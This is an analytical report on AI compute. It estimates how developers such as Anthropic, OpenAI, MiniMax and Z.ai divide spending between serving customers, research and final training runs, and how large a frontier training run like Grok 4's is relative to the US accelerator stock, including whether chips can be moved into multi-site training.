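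The split between serving and research depends on Anthropic's own bookkeeping. The company runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the same accelerator can serve customers in the afternoon and run an experiment at night. Anthropic decides how much of the bill to count as cost of revenue, and it doesn't disclose how it divides its compute. Counting less makes serving look more profitable. That matters to Anthropic because it planned to sell about 800 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, or roughly $60 billion in total, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). There is no sign that Anthropic has skewed the figures, but another company could divide the same workload differently.

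Anthropic's split has also moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI's. Paying customers' share of its compute bill fell from 44% to 27% in a year, although revenue grew 14-fold. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development and $2.7 billion on inference in the whole of 2025, which puts inference at 40%, between those two shares. The $2.7 billion comes from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, which means that serving customers cost 60% of revenue.

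The share fell partly because Anthropic earned much more from each dollar of compute, and partly because it didn't have enough compute to serve everyone. The prospectus says that customer demand has consistently exceeded supply, so Anthropic would have spent more on serving if it had had more accelerators. The 27% therefore partly reflects how Anthropic chose to ration its capacity.

### The third quarter

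The amount of compute being divided is changing quickly. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that the company's compute bill rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Anthropic reported its third-quarter figures on November 2, in the first amendment to its prospectus. The bill for those three months was $9.9 billion, more than for the whole first half of the year, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. The total for the first nine months was $18.8 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

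Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its third-quarter bill, on compute rented under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the amendment as stating that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic buys it when demand exceeds the capacity it has already arranged, which suggests that much of it went to customers. If all of it did, serving paying customers and free users accounted for at least half of the quarter's spending.

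The share may instead have hardly changed. Anthropic spent 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving paying customers in the first half. At the same rate, it would have spent $2.5 billion of its $17.0 billion third-quarter revenue on serving, or 25% of its compute bill. Serving probably cost somewhat more than that, because the short-term compute was expensive. But Anthropic pools its accelerators, so renting more to meet demand could also have let it keep older capacity for research.

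### MiniMax and Z.ai

The only other estimates of how much development spending goes to final runs cover two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose what they spent on compute for research and development. They had also published most of their models, often with enough detail to estimate the training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used this information to estimate that final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

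The method resembles the one used for OpenAI's smaller models. Denain and Wu divide a model's training FLOP by the speed an accelerator achieves in practice, then multiply the resulting accelerator-hours by a rental price. They assume Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower links between chips, at a utilization of 15 to 35% for ordinary training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at 25% utilization needs about 1.1 million H800-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. To get a range for the total, they repeat the calculation 50,000 times with different values for the price, the utilization and any FLOP counts the companies did not publish.

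The share of MiniMax's development spending that went to final runs depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models' final runs, the share is 12.2%, close to the shares at OpenAI and Z.ai. That figure is too low, because the spending total still includes the research for those runs.

Sources also disagree about MiniMax's development spending, the denominator of its 22.6% share. Denain and Wu give $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI lists $142 million for only the last nine of those months. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent more over the full year and the 22.6% is too high. Z.ai's true share is probably a little lower as well, because its disclosed spending covers rented compute but not the hardware it owns.

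MiniMax and Z.ai both spent much less on inference than OpenAI or Anthropic did. MiniMax spent $38 million in the first nine months of 2025, or 21% of its compute bill, and Z.ai spent $9 million in the first half of that year, or 5%. Neither had many paying customers yet, so these shares are a poor guide to how a frontier developer divides its compute.

The final-run shares are more informative, because a company that follows the frontier should need fewer experiments. It can read what others publish, train on the outputs of better models and skip ideas that have already failed elsewhere. MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on, fits this expectation. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is about the same as OpenAI's. The data cover only three companies and have wide error ranges, so they can't settle whether followers need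 fewer experiments. But even MiniMax and Z.ai used most of their development compute for something other than final runs.

### What the rest of development compute is for

Before a final run, researchers have to choose the model's design, its training data and dozens of settings. Testing each choice at full size would take far too much compute, so they train a series of smaller models, measure how performance changes with size and extrapolate to the full run. Together, these scaling experiments can use more compute than the final run. If each one uses 1% of the final run's compute, for example, 200 of them use twice as much as the run itself. Most of the experiments test ideas that aren't used in the final model.

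Another large use is having existing models generate synthetic data, such as solutions to mathematics problems. If only one solution in ten is good enough to train on, the developer has to generate ten for each one it uses. Epoch AI counts this as development spending but not as part of the final run, even when the data is made for one model.

Developers also train large models that they never release. Some perform worse than expected, or developers find a better design before training ends. Others are useful only inside the company, for example to generate data for a smaller model that is cheaper to serve. In the accounts, an abandoned model looks the same as an experiment, though it may have cost as much as a final run.

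In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Most of the compute goes to generating the attempts, which is inference. Denain and Wu count this work as part of the final run when it results in a released model, but it counts as research when researchers are testing a new set of tasks or a new way of scoring.

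Developers' own staff also use the models, increasingly as agents that write code and run experiments with little supervision. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. The amount of compute this internal use takes is not public, but its cost is included in the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, so part of that sum is for running finished models.

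Some of this work is easier to postpone than the rest. A developer could pause its scaling experiments for a few months to enlarge a final run, but it would then have less research to use in the next run. The developer could not easily skip producing synthetic data or reinforcement learning tasks, because the final run depends on them. Therefore, only part of the two thirds of OpenAI's spending that went to neither users nor final runs could be moved to final runs.

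### Spending, chip time and FLOP

Final runs take a larger share of the FLOP than of the money. Engineers spend months tuning a final run so that its accelerators are rarely idle. Experiments fail, need debugging and leave accelerators idle between jobs, while the developer still pays to rent them. Denain and Wu mention this gap but don't estimate it. The table shows the effect if the rest of development ran at half the utilization of final runs, an assumption made only for illustration.

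| Developer | Development spending | Final runs' share of spending | Their share of FLOP, if other work runs at half the utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 18% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 22% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 37% |

The correction could be smaller for newer models, because reinforcement learning also lowers the utilization of final runs, though it is unclear by how much. Denain and Wu give a utilization of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. At the midpoint of the lower range, the same amount of reinforcement learning would take about three times as much computing capacity as at the midpoint of the higher range.

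The share of spending is the more useful measure of how much compute developers could move to final runs, because it is closer to the share of accelerator time. A developer that moves an accelerator from experiments to a final run moves all of the accelerator's hours, including those when it was idle. If the final run uses the accelerator twice as efficiently as the experiments did, the developer gets twice as many FLOP from it.

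Spending is still an imperfect measure of accelerator time because prices differ between chips and contracts. If Anthropic serves customers mostly on its cheaper chips, customers get more than 27% of its computing capacity.

The shares also depend on what counts as part of the final run. If OpenAI had spent $250 million in 2024 on generating data specifically for its released models, counting that as part of the final runs would raise their share of development spending from about 10% to 15%. The boundary is harder to set when developers build one model from another. OpenAI's early reasoning models probably started from GPT-4o, so Epoch AI counted the training of GPT-4o once and added only the extra training for each later model. Including all the earlier training in every model's total would count some of the same compute several times.

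### Whether inference takes most AI compute

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic can be right even if inference takes most AI compute, as people often claim. The figures cover only two developers, while the claim is usually about all AI chips.

About 10 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide at the end of 2025 were outside the five frontier developers. Much of that capacity probably ran inference, including for recommender systems, which Epoch AI lists among its likely uses. If the five developers used 40% of their 6.1 million H100-equivalents for serving, and everyone else used 80% of theirs for inference, inference took 65% of the world total. With the same 40% serving share, inference would take more than half of the total if it used more than about 56% of the capacity outside the five developers. No public source measures that percentage, so it is plausible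 but unproven that inference takes most of the world's AI compute.

The answer also depends on whether the claim counts inference done for development, such as generating synthetic data, making attempts in reinforcement learning and using agents inside the company. If these uses took two fifths of Anthropic's $5.93 billion, running models made up about 60% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026, though users accounted for at most 34% of the bill.

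The claim is also true of OpenAI if "training" means only final runs. In 2024 the company spent nearly four times as much on inference as on final runs, but its spending on inference was less than half its total spending on development.

Developers have a reason to limit the share of their compute that they use to serve customers. Dwarkesh argues that a company spending most of its compute on inference is in effect declaring that progress has stalled, because it no longer considers better models worth the investment. But he also points out that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year, while developers' compute grows about threefold. For revenue to keep growing faster than compute, developers would have to earn more from each accelerator or use a larger share of their accelerators for customers.

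## The size of one frontier training run against the US stock

Grok 4's training run, the largest with a published estimate, used roughly 2 to 3% of the AI computing capacity running in the United States in mid-2025. It used that much for about three months, so it averaged under 1% over the year. Developers have published too little about their 2026 runs for outsiders to know the current share. Plausible values for late 2026 range from under 1% to about 6%.

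### From FLOP to accelerators

The number of accelerators a run needs depends on its total FLOP, the specified speed of each accelerator, the utilization and the length of the run:

accelerators needed = total FLOP ÷ (specified speed × utilization × seconds)

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which SpaceXAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Doing that much computation in 90 days would take about 186,000 H100s at 35% utilization. An H100's specified speed for 16-bit numbers is 989 teraFLOP (trillion FLOP) per second, so at 35% utilization it achieves about 346, or 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and would need fewer than 8,000 H100s over the same period.

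The 90 days and the 35% are assumptions, and another estimate suggests that Grok 4 needed fewer accelerators. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, at a cost of $490 million, based on what is known about the training of its predecessor, Grok 3. That is equivalent to 114,000 H100s running for 90 days.

The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Doing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 246 million H100-hours would require each H100 to average 565 teraFLOP per second, or 57% of its 16-bit speed. That is unusually high for a large run, but it is only 29% of the chip's 8-bit speed, so the estimates could both be right if SpaceXAI did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Otherwise, at least one is wrong. Both rely largely on the company's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as "often vague".

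SpaceXAI trained Grok 4 at its Colossus site in Memphis, where Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The run could hardly have used more than that, whatever the true utilization was.

### The stock when the run took place

If installation takes three months, about 9 million H100-equivalents were probably running worldwide in mid-2025, compared with about 16 million at the end of the year, when Grok 4 had already been on sale for months. The mid-2025 figure is the number buyers had probably received by the end of March. According to Epoch AI's sales estimates, they had received about 12 million by the end of June, and sales were growing by about 25% every three months. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of future AI development published in April 2025, gave a similar world stock of 10 million.

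Epoch AI's dataset of AI supercomputers provides some direct evidence on the US share, which the earlier estimate of 70% lacked. The United States had about 75% of the computing power in the dataset, and China had 15%. The dataset covers large clusters, so the US share of all accelerators could be different, but 75% is within the 60 to 80% range that seemed reasonable before. A 75% share would imply a US stock of about 6.8 million H100-equivalents in mid-2025 and 12 million at the end of the year.

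A run on 186,000 H100s would have used 2.7% of the US stock in mid-2025, and a run on 114,000 would have used 1.7%. All of Colossus 1 would have been 4.1%. The 186,000 H100s are only 1.5% of the stock at the end of the year, so using the year-end figure would understate the run's share by almost half. If installation were slower and took two quarters, about 5 million H100-equivalents would have been running in the United States in mid-2025, and 186,000 would have been 3.7% of them.

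Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, gives a similar figure. It states in a footnote that individual frontier runs use about 2.5% of installed capacity while they operate. The footnote doesn't show the calculation, but other numbers in the report allow a rough reconstruction. The report puts the available stock at 3.7 million H100-equivalents in mid-2024, growing 2.3-fold a year, which would make 8.5 million by mid-2025. A 2.5% share of that is about 210,000, slightly more than the 186,000 from the formula. That stock is worldwide, and if 75% of it was in the United States, a run located there would have used 3.3% of US capacity.

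### How the assumptions change the answer

The table starts from the worked example and changes the assumptions named in each row.

| Run | H100s needed | Share of US stock, mid-2025 (6.8 million) | Share of US stock, end of 2025 (12 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 90 days, 35% utilization, 16-bit | 186,000 | 2.7% | 1.5% |
| 60 days | 279,000 | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| 180 days | 93,000 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
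| 20% utilization | 325,000 | 4.8% | 2.7% |
| 50% utilization | 130,000 | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 93,000 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Ten times the FLOP | 1,860,000 | 27% | 15% |
| Ten times the FLOP, 180 days | 929,000 | 14% | 8% |

Some of these rows can't apply to Grok 4. A 90-day run at 20% utilization would have needed more accelerators than Colossus 1 has, and a 60-day run at 35% utilization would have needed all of them.

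The row for 8-bit arithmetic assumes that utilization stays at 35% when the specified speed doubles. In practice the saving is usually smaller, because some steps of training need more precise numbers.

Utilization also varies within a run, and Denain and Wu assume that it is much lower in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training. If utilization is 40% in ordinary training and 10% in reinforcement learning, a run that spends a tenth of its FLOP on reinforcement learning averages 31% and needs about 211,000 H100s for 90 days. With half of the FLOP in reinforcement learning, the average drops to 16% and the run needs about 406,000. A developer that shifts its training toward reinforcement learning can therefore need nearly twice as many accelerators for the same total FLOP. As a result, a run's FLOP is a worse guide to its share of the stock than when developers did nearly all their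 training in one efficient phase.

### Peak share and yearly average

A run that uses 2.7% of the US stock for 90 days uses about 0.7% of the stock's capacity over a year, if the stock stays the same size. The peak share, 2.7%, is the one to use when estimating how much larger a run could be, because all of a run's accelerators have to be available at the same time. The 0.7% yearly average is more useful for estimating how much other work the run displaces.

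OpenAI's spending offers a check on the average without relying on the Grok 4 estimates. Final training runs took about 7% of its compute spending in 2024. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the computing capacity running worldwide, according to Epoch AI. If the 7% share still applied, OpenAI's final runs used 0.7 to 1.1% of world capacity on average, or 0.9 to 1.5% of US capacity if they were all in the United States.

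This estimate combines figures from two different years and probably overstates the share in both, because OpenAI had a smaller share of world capacity in 2024, and its largest release in 2025, GPT-5, took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Still, the result is on the order of 1% for all of a large developer's final training runs in a year, which is compatible with 0.7% for Grok 4 alone.

Extending this to all five frontier developers means assuming that each used 7% of its capacity for final runs. Together they had 38 to 47% of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025, depending on installation times. Their final runs would have used about 3% of world capacity over the year, or about 4% of US capacity if they all took place in the US.

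The assumption is weak, because the other four developers could divide their compute quite differently from OpenAI. SpaceXAI, for example, had less capacity to spread over its projects. If it averaged 400,000 H100-equivalents in 2025, which is a guess, the 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 were 7% of its computing that year. If the run instead used 186,000 H100s for 90 days, it took about 11%. SpaceXAI trained other models in 2025, so its total for final runs must have been higher. But even if all five developers used an average of 15% of their compute for final runs, twice OpenAI's share, those runs would have used less than a tenth of US capacity.

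Combined use could peak above the average if developers train at the same time. Five simultaneous runs as large as Grok 4's would have used 14% of the mid-2025 US stock. There is no evidence that the other four developers trained anything that large in 2025. The only other model of similar size in Epoch AI's list of large models is Grok 3, also from SpaceXAI, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and labels that figure speculative.

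### How fast runs are growing

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The world's computing capacity has grown about half as fast, which suggests that the largest run's share of the stock doubles every year.

The peak share has probably grown more slowly than that, because part of the increase in FLOP came from longer runs. Epoch AI found that the power used by frontier runs grew 2.1-fold a year and their total energy about threefold, which implies that their length grew about 1.4-fold. If total FLOP grew 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range in *AI in 2030*, the computing capacity in use at any one moment grew about 3.2-fold. The report estimates that the stock grew 2.3-fold, so the peak share rose by about 40% a year.

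Two runs with hardware evidence, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, are consistent with this but can't confirm it. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. That would be 1.4 to 3.6% of the US stock in mid-2024 if 75% of the 3.7 million H100-equivalents then available worldwide were in the United States. Grok 4's share a year later was 1.7 to 2.7%.

Runs can't keep getting longer for many more years. If a run takes too long, a rival can start later with better chips and methods and finish with a better model. *AI in 2030* therefore expects runs may not grow much beyond their typical length of a few months. Once runs stop getting longer, a developer that wants five times as many FLOP must use nearly five times as much computing capacity at once, apart from gains in utilization. A frontier run's share of the stock would then rise about as fast as the simple comparison suggests.

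### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

The growth trend describes the runs with the most compute, which don't always produce the best models. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks although it very likely used less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to changes in post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text (pre-training).

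Until September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods for reasoning models then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could use them to get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Tripling the post-training budget would then add $4 million, compared with $40 million for tripling the pre-training budget.

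This explains why a smaller run was enough, but OpenAI could also have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and got a better result. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a larger model requires more experiments, each experiment takes longer, and staff have to design enough suitable tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead of OpenAI's at programming. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model and released it.

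The saving applied only to the final run. OpenAI's spending on development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably cost more to develop in total than GPT-4.5. Development spending can rise even when the final run is smaller, because working out the new methods takes many experiments.

Epoch AI expected the pause in growth to be short. It cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of the pre-training budget would match that budget after eight months, and further growth would require a larger total budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It noted that developers might run short of good data or of tasks for reinforcement learning, which would slow the growth of training runs.

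Developers don't always train the largest model they can. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, but GPT-5, its main release that year, took less compute to train than the one before. The largest run's share of the US stock can therefore be small because of how the developer chose to train, even when the developer has the accelerators for a larger run.

### The missing estimates for 2026

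OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but no one has published an estimate of its training compute, so it can't be used to test the prediction. That month, Epoch AI still described Grok 4, released 14 months earlier, as the largest known training run. Larger runs may have gone unrecorded, because data on models whose developers keep the details secret have been scarce since early 2025.

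When a developer discloses a model's size and the amount of training data, or the hardware and length of the training run, analysts can calculate the training compute fairly directly. Otherwise, Epoch AI has often inferred it from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then finds the compute on that curve that matches the unknown model's score. It takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate. When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

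Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ widely by method. The estimate from test scores is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The midpoints of the hardware estimate, 63,000 H100s for 122 days, give about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35% utilization, or 3.6 times as much. The hardware estimate seems more reliable because it uses satellite images of the data center, but its high end is more than four times its low end.

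Epoch AI doesn't estimate training compute from test scores for reasoning models, because these models also use extra compute when they answer questions, so their scores don't have the same relationship to training compute. This rules out the method for most of the leading models since 2025. For those models, Epoch AI has to guess from the developer's resources and earlier models. For Claude Opus 4, it started from a smaller Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at perhaps 1 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and reasoned that the larger model probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

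The largest training run of late 2026 can be roughly bounded even without data on it. About 20 to 25 million H100-equivalents were running in the United States at the end of September, if the US share was 75%. If no developer had trained anything larger than Grok 4, the largest run would need 186,000 of them, or less than 1% of the US stock. If training compute had grown fivefold a year since Grok 4's release, the largest run would be about 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Over 90 days, it would need about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, or 5 to 6% of the stock.

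A single site could now host a run of that size. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 is the largest known AI data center, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A training run that used all of it for 90 days at 35% utilization could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4. That would use 6 to 8% of the US stock, but SpaceXAI would need to take back the part of the site it has rented to Anthropic. To train on a much larger share, a developer would have to connect several data centers.

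## Which chips can technically be moved to a training run

Many accelerators that now serve users could contribute to a frontier training run, but fewer could join its pretraining. When serving users, a single server or rack holds a copy of the model, answers requests, and rarely needs to communicate with the thousands of other copies. In pretraining, all the accelerators work on a single model and depend on each other at every step.

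The accelerators that developers use for experiments are the easiest to move, because most of them already sit in training clusters with suitable network links and software. A developer could stop the experiments and start a larger training run within days, but it would lose the research those experiments would have produced.

### Links between accelerators

Pretraining usually relies on data parallelism, in which each group of accelerators has its own copy of the model and processes different text. Each group uses its text to calculate how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, should change. All the groups then average their results and update their copies before the next step begins, so one late group delays the others.

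A model with a trillion parameters produces 2 terabytes of updates per training step, at two bytes per parameter. Sending them between two data centers over a 5-gigabit-per-second connection would take 53 minutes, while the computing for a step might take ten seconds. Microsoft's network between its AI data centers carries up to 400 terabits per second, according to Lockwood in *multicluster training*. If a run could use all of that capacity, the same transfer would take 0.04 seconds.

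Large models don't fit on one accelerator, so developers also have to divide each copy. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this. Divisions that split single calculations, long texts or specialized parts of the model need the fastest links, so Meta keeps them within a "zone" inside one building. Pipeline parallelism, which puts successive layers of the model on different accelerators, can span several zones. Only data parallelism crosses between buildings, so just 11.3% of the traffic does.

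Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that a run with more GPUs has to move more data per second, both within each GPU and between GPUs. Ten times as many accelerators therefore provide less than ten times as much training, unless the links also improve.

Some serving clusters have fast links. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, moves some of its serving nodes to research and training at night, according to its own account in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. Each node is a server with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs and uses the same number formats for serving as for training. This shows that the switch works on suitable hardware, but DeepSeek's serving fleet peaked at only about 2,200 GPUs, so it doesn't show that the switch works at frontier scale.

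### The size of a site

A run at a single site can use at most 6 to 8% of the US stock, which is the share at Colossus 2. Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Even one site usually consists of several buildings. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building, but for Llama 4 it used more than 100,000 across several. The links between Meta's buildings can carry only a third to an eighth of the traffic the GPUs could generate. Messages also take longer between buildings, where the slowest 1% take at least 85 microseconds, compared with 40 within one building. Li and colleagues report high utilization despite this, but don't give a figure.

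They also argue that power limits prevent a single location from supporting hundreds of thousands of GPUs in one synchronized run. The limit appears to be higher, since Colossus 2's capacity corresponds to several hundred thousand recent GPUs. Whether one run could use all of them is not public.

### Memory

Training needs much more memory than serving. A common training setup uses 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter itself, its latest update and running averages of earlier updates. Serving the same model with 8-bit numbers takes one byte per parameter. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs 16 terabytes for training, the memory of 200 H100s, and one terabyte for serving, the memory of about 13, before counting the text being processed.

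A frontier run uses far more than 200 accelerators, so total memory isn't a problem. But if each accelerator has little memory, the developer has to divide the model more finely, which adds traffic on the fastest links. Memory therefore mainly rules out small clusters and low-memory chips.

### Chip types and their software

Some companies design accelerators mainly for inference, with less memory or slower links, but some of these can still be used for training. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) combined Google's large TPU v5p with chips from its smaller and cheaper "e" line. They gave each group a different number of chips to make up for the difference in memory. Accelerators that Meta designed to rank posts and advertisements would be harder to convert, but the estimates of the US stock already leave out Meta's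 own chips.

Software is a bigger obstacle. Engineers tune training code for one type of accelerator, and code for Nvidia GPUs needs substantial rewriting to run well on TPUs or Trainium. Anthropic's fleet was probably about half Trainium2 by power at the end of 2025, so unless the company can make different types work together, its largest pretraining run can use only about half of the fleet.

Mixing chip types also slows down the faster chips, because in ordinary data parallelism every group waits for the slowest. In the test with two types of TPU, the slowest groups were 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of variation. The chips spent 84% of their time on useful work when the groups waited for each other, and 100% when they didn't. The model's average score on text benchmarks was about the same without waiting (55.3) as with it (54.4).

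The model had only 2 billion parameters, and both types of chip came from Google and used the same software. The test is good evidence that a developer can mix neighboring chip generations from one maker, but it provides little evidence about combining TPUs with Nvidia GPUs.

### Older generations

An Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's sales data. It also needs more power than an H100 to do the same work. Epoch AI puts server power at about 810 watts per A100, 1,275 per H100 and 1,830 per GPU in a GB200 rack. Per H100-equivalent, that is about 2,600 watts for the A100, 1,275 for the H100 and 720 for the GB200. An owner short of power might therefore switch off its A100s rather than move them to a training run.

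Little of the stock is too old to train large models, though. Accelerators sold in 2022 and 2023 make up less than 4% of the capacity that buyers had received by September 2026, and many of them are H100s, which can still do so. Sales shift quickly to newer chips. By January 2026, the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

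### Training across several sites

A developer that wants more accelerators than one site holds has to send updates over long distances. It can do this at every training step if the connection is fast enough and the software hides the delay. Nvidia tested this in 2025 with a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half about 1,000 kilometers away in Ashburn, Virginia.

The GPUs at each site first combined their updates, so only the totals traveled between the cities. The software also sent the totals in pieces while the GPUs kept computing. Utilization was 49%, compared with 51% when all the GPUs were in Chicago, so the run lost less than 4% of its speed. The sites still synchronized at every step, so there is no obvious reason for the model to be worse. But a run of Grok 4's size would need about 60 times as many GPUs.

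Other methods synchronize less often. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind developed, each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps. The sites then average the changes made to their copies since the last exchange and apply the result to every copy. If they exchange updates every 500 steps instead of every step, they send 1/500 as much data. In the earlier example, the 53-minute transfer could then finish within the 83 minutes of computing between exchanges, if the sites keep computing during the transfer.

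The disadvantage is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes a trade-off between communication savings and the quality of the combined update. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that researchers had demonstrated the method on models of up to 10 billion parameters, but had rarely checked how those models performed after further training for specific tasks.

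Decoupled DiLoCo, the 2026 version, divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one at each step. A central program combines the fragments from whichever groups are ready, so a slow or broken group doesn't hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. This was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization, a weak comparison because nobody would choose to synchronize at every step over such slow connections. In a better comparison, Google trained models with each method on suitable hardware, and average benchmark accuracy was 64.1% with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4% with the conventional method.

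These models are far smaller than frontier models. The paper's largest training run was probably that of a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, that is 3 × 10²² FLOP, about 1/17,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. Douillard and colleagues found no sign that the method gets worse as models grow, but the largest model they compared had 9 billion parameters.

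| Run or test | Size | Distance | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 H100s (Epoch AI's estimate) | Several clusters, distance not published | Not published |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Over 100,000 GPUs | Several buildings, probably within tens of kilometers | No figure |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 3,072 GPUs, 340 billion parameters | About 1,000 km | Under 4% of speed |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | 12 billion parameters | Four US regions | 0.3 points of accuracy, in a comparison of related models |

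Developers have trained frontier models across several buildings or clusters, and smaller models on chips spread across the country. No published training run combines frontier scale, long distances between sites and a measured loss.

### Projections for larger runs

Some of Google's strongest results for Decoupled DiLoCo come from simulations. Training across eight data centers would need 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth with Decoupled DiLoCo and 198 with ordinary data parallelism. In a simulated run on 1.2 million chips, a chip fails every 26 seconds, even though each one fails only about once a year. Decoupled DiLoCo would keep 88% of the computing time useful in that run, compared with 27% for ordinary data parallelism and 58% for a version of it that continues with fewer chips after a failure. Google's real experiments used thousands of chips.

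Nvidia expects that its software could eventually join more than 500,000 GPUs at several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a larger run, using 10 gigawatts across 23 sites linked by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, is technically feasible. That plan relies on new data centers next to gas power plants, so a construction freeze would block it, but its argument about the network also applies to existing sites.

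The amount of new cable matters because laying it inside a data center might count as upgrading under the moratorium bill. The bill's definition covers what is on a site, so fiber between sites may be exempt. If that fiber isn't exempt, methods that work over existing connections become much more valuable.

Distance also causes problems that don't show up in simple bandwidth calculations. Li and colleagues found that Meta's links between regions lose data packets over 20 times as often as links within a building. The best way to divide training between sites also depends on the model's design. In a test on 128 GPUs with scarce bandwidth between clusters, pipeline parallelism across the slow link was 49% faster than data parallelism for a model with 128 "experts" (specialized parts, only a few of which are active at a time). For a model without experts, data parallelism was 28% faster. A developer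 that moved a run to several sites would have to retune it, and choosing the wrong method could make the run much slower.

### What reinforcement learning changes

Reinforcement learning alternates between generating attempts and updating the model. The update needs closely linked accelerators, just as pretraining does. Generating attempts is inference, so each server can work on its own and send back its results.

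Generation takes most of the total training time. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured its share at more than 70%, and *RLBoost* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured up to 73%. Both used models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the share could differ for a frontier model.

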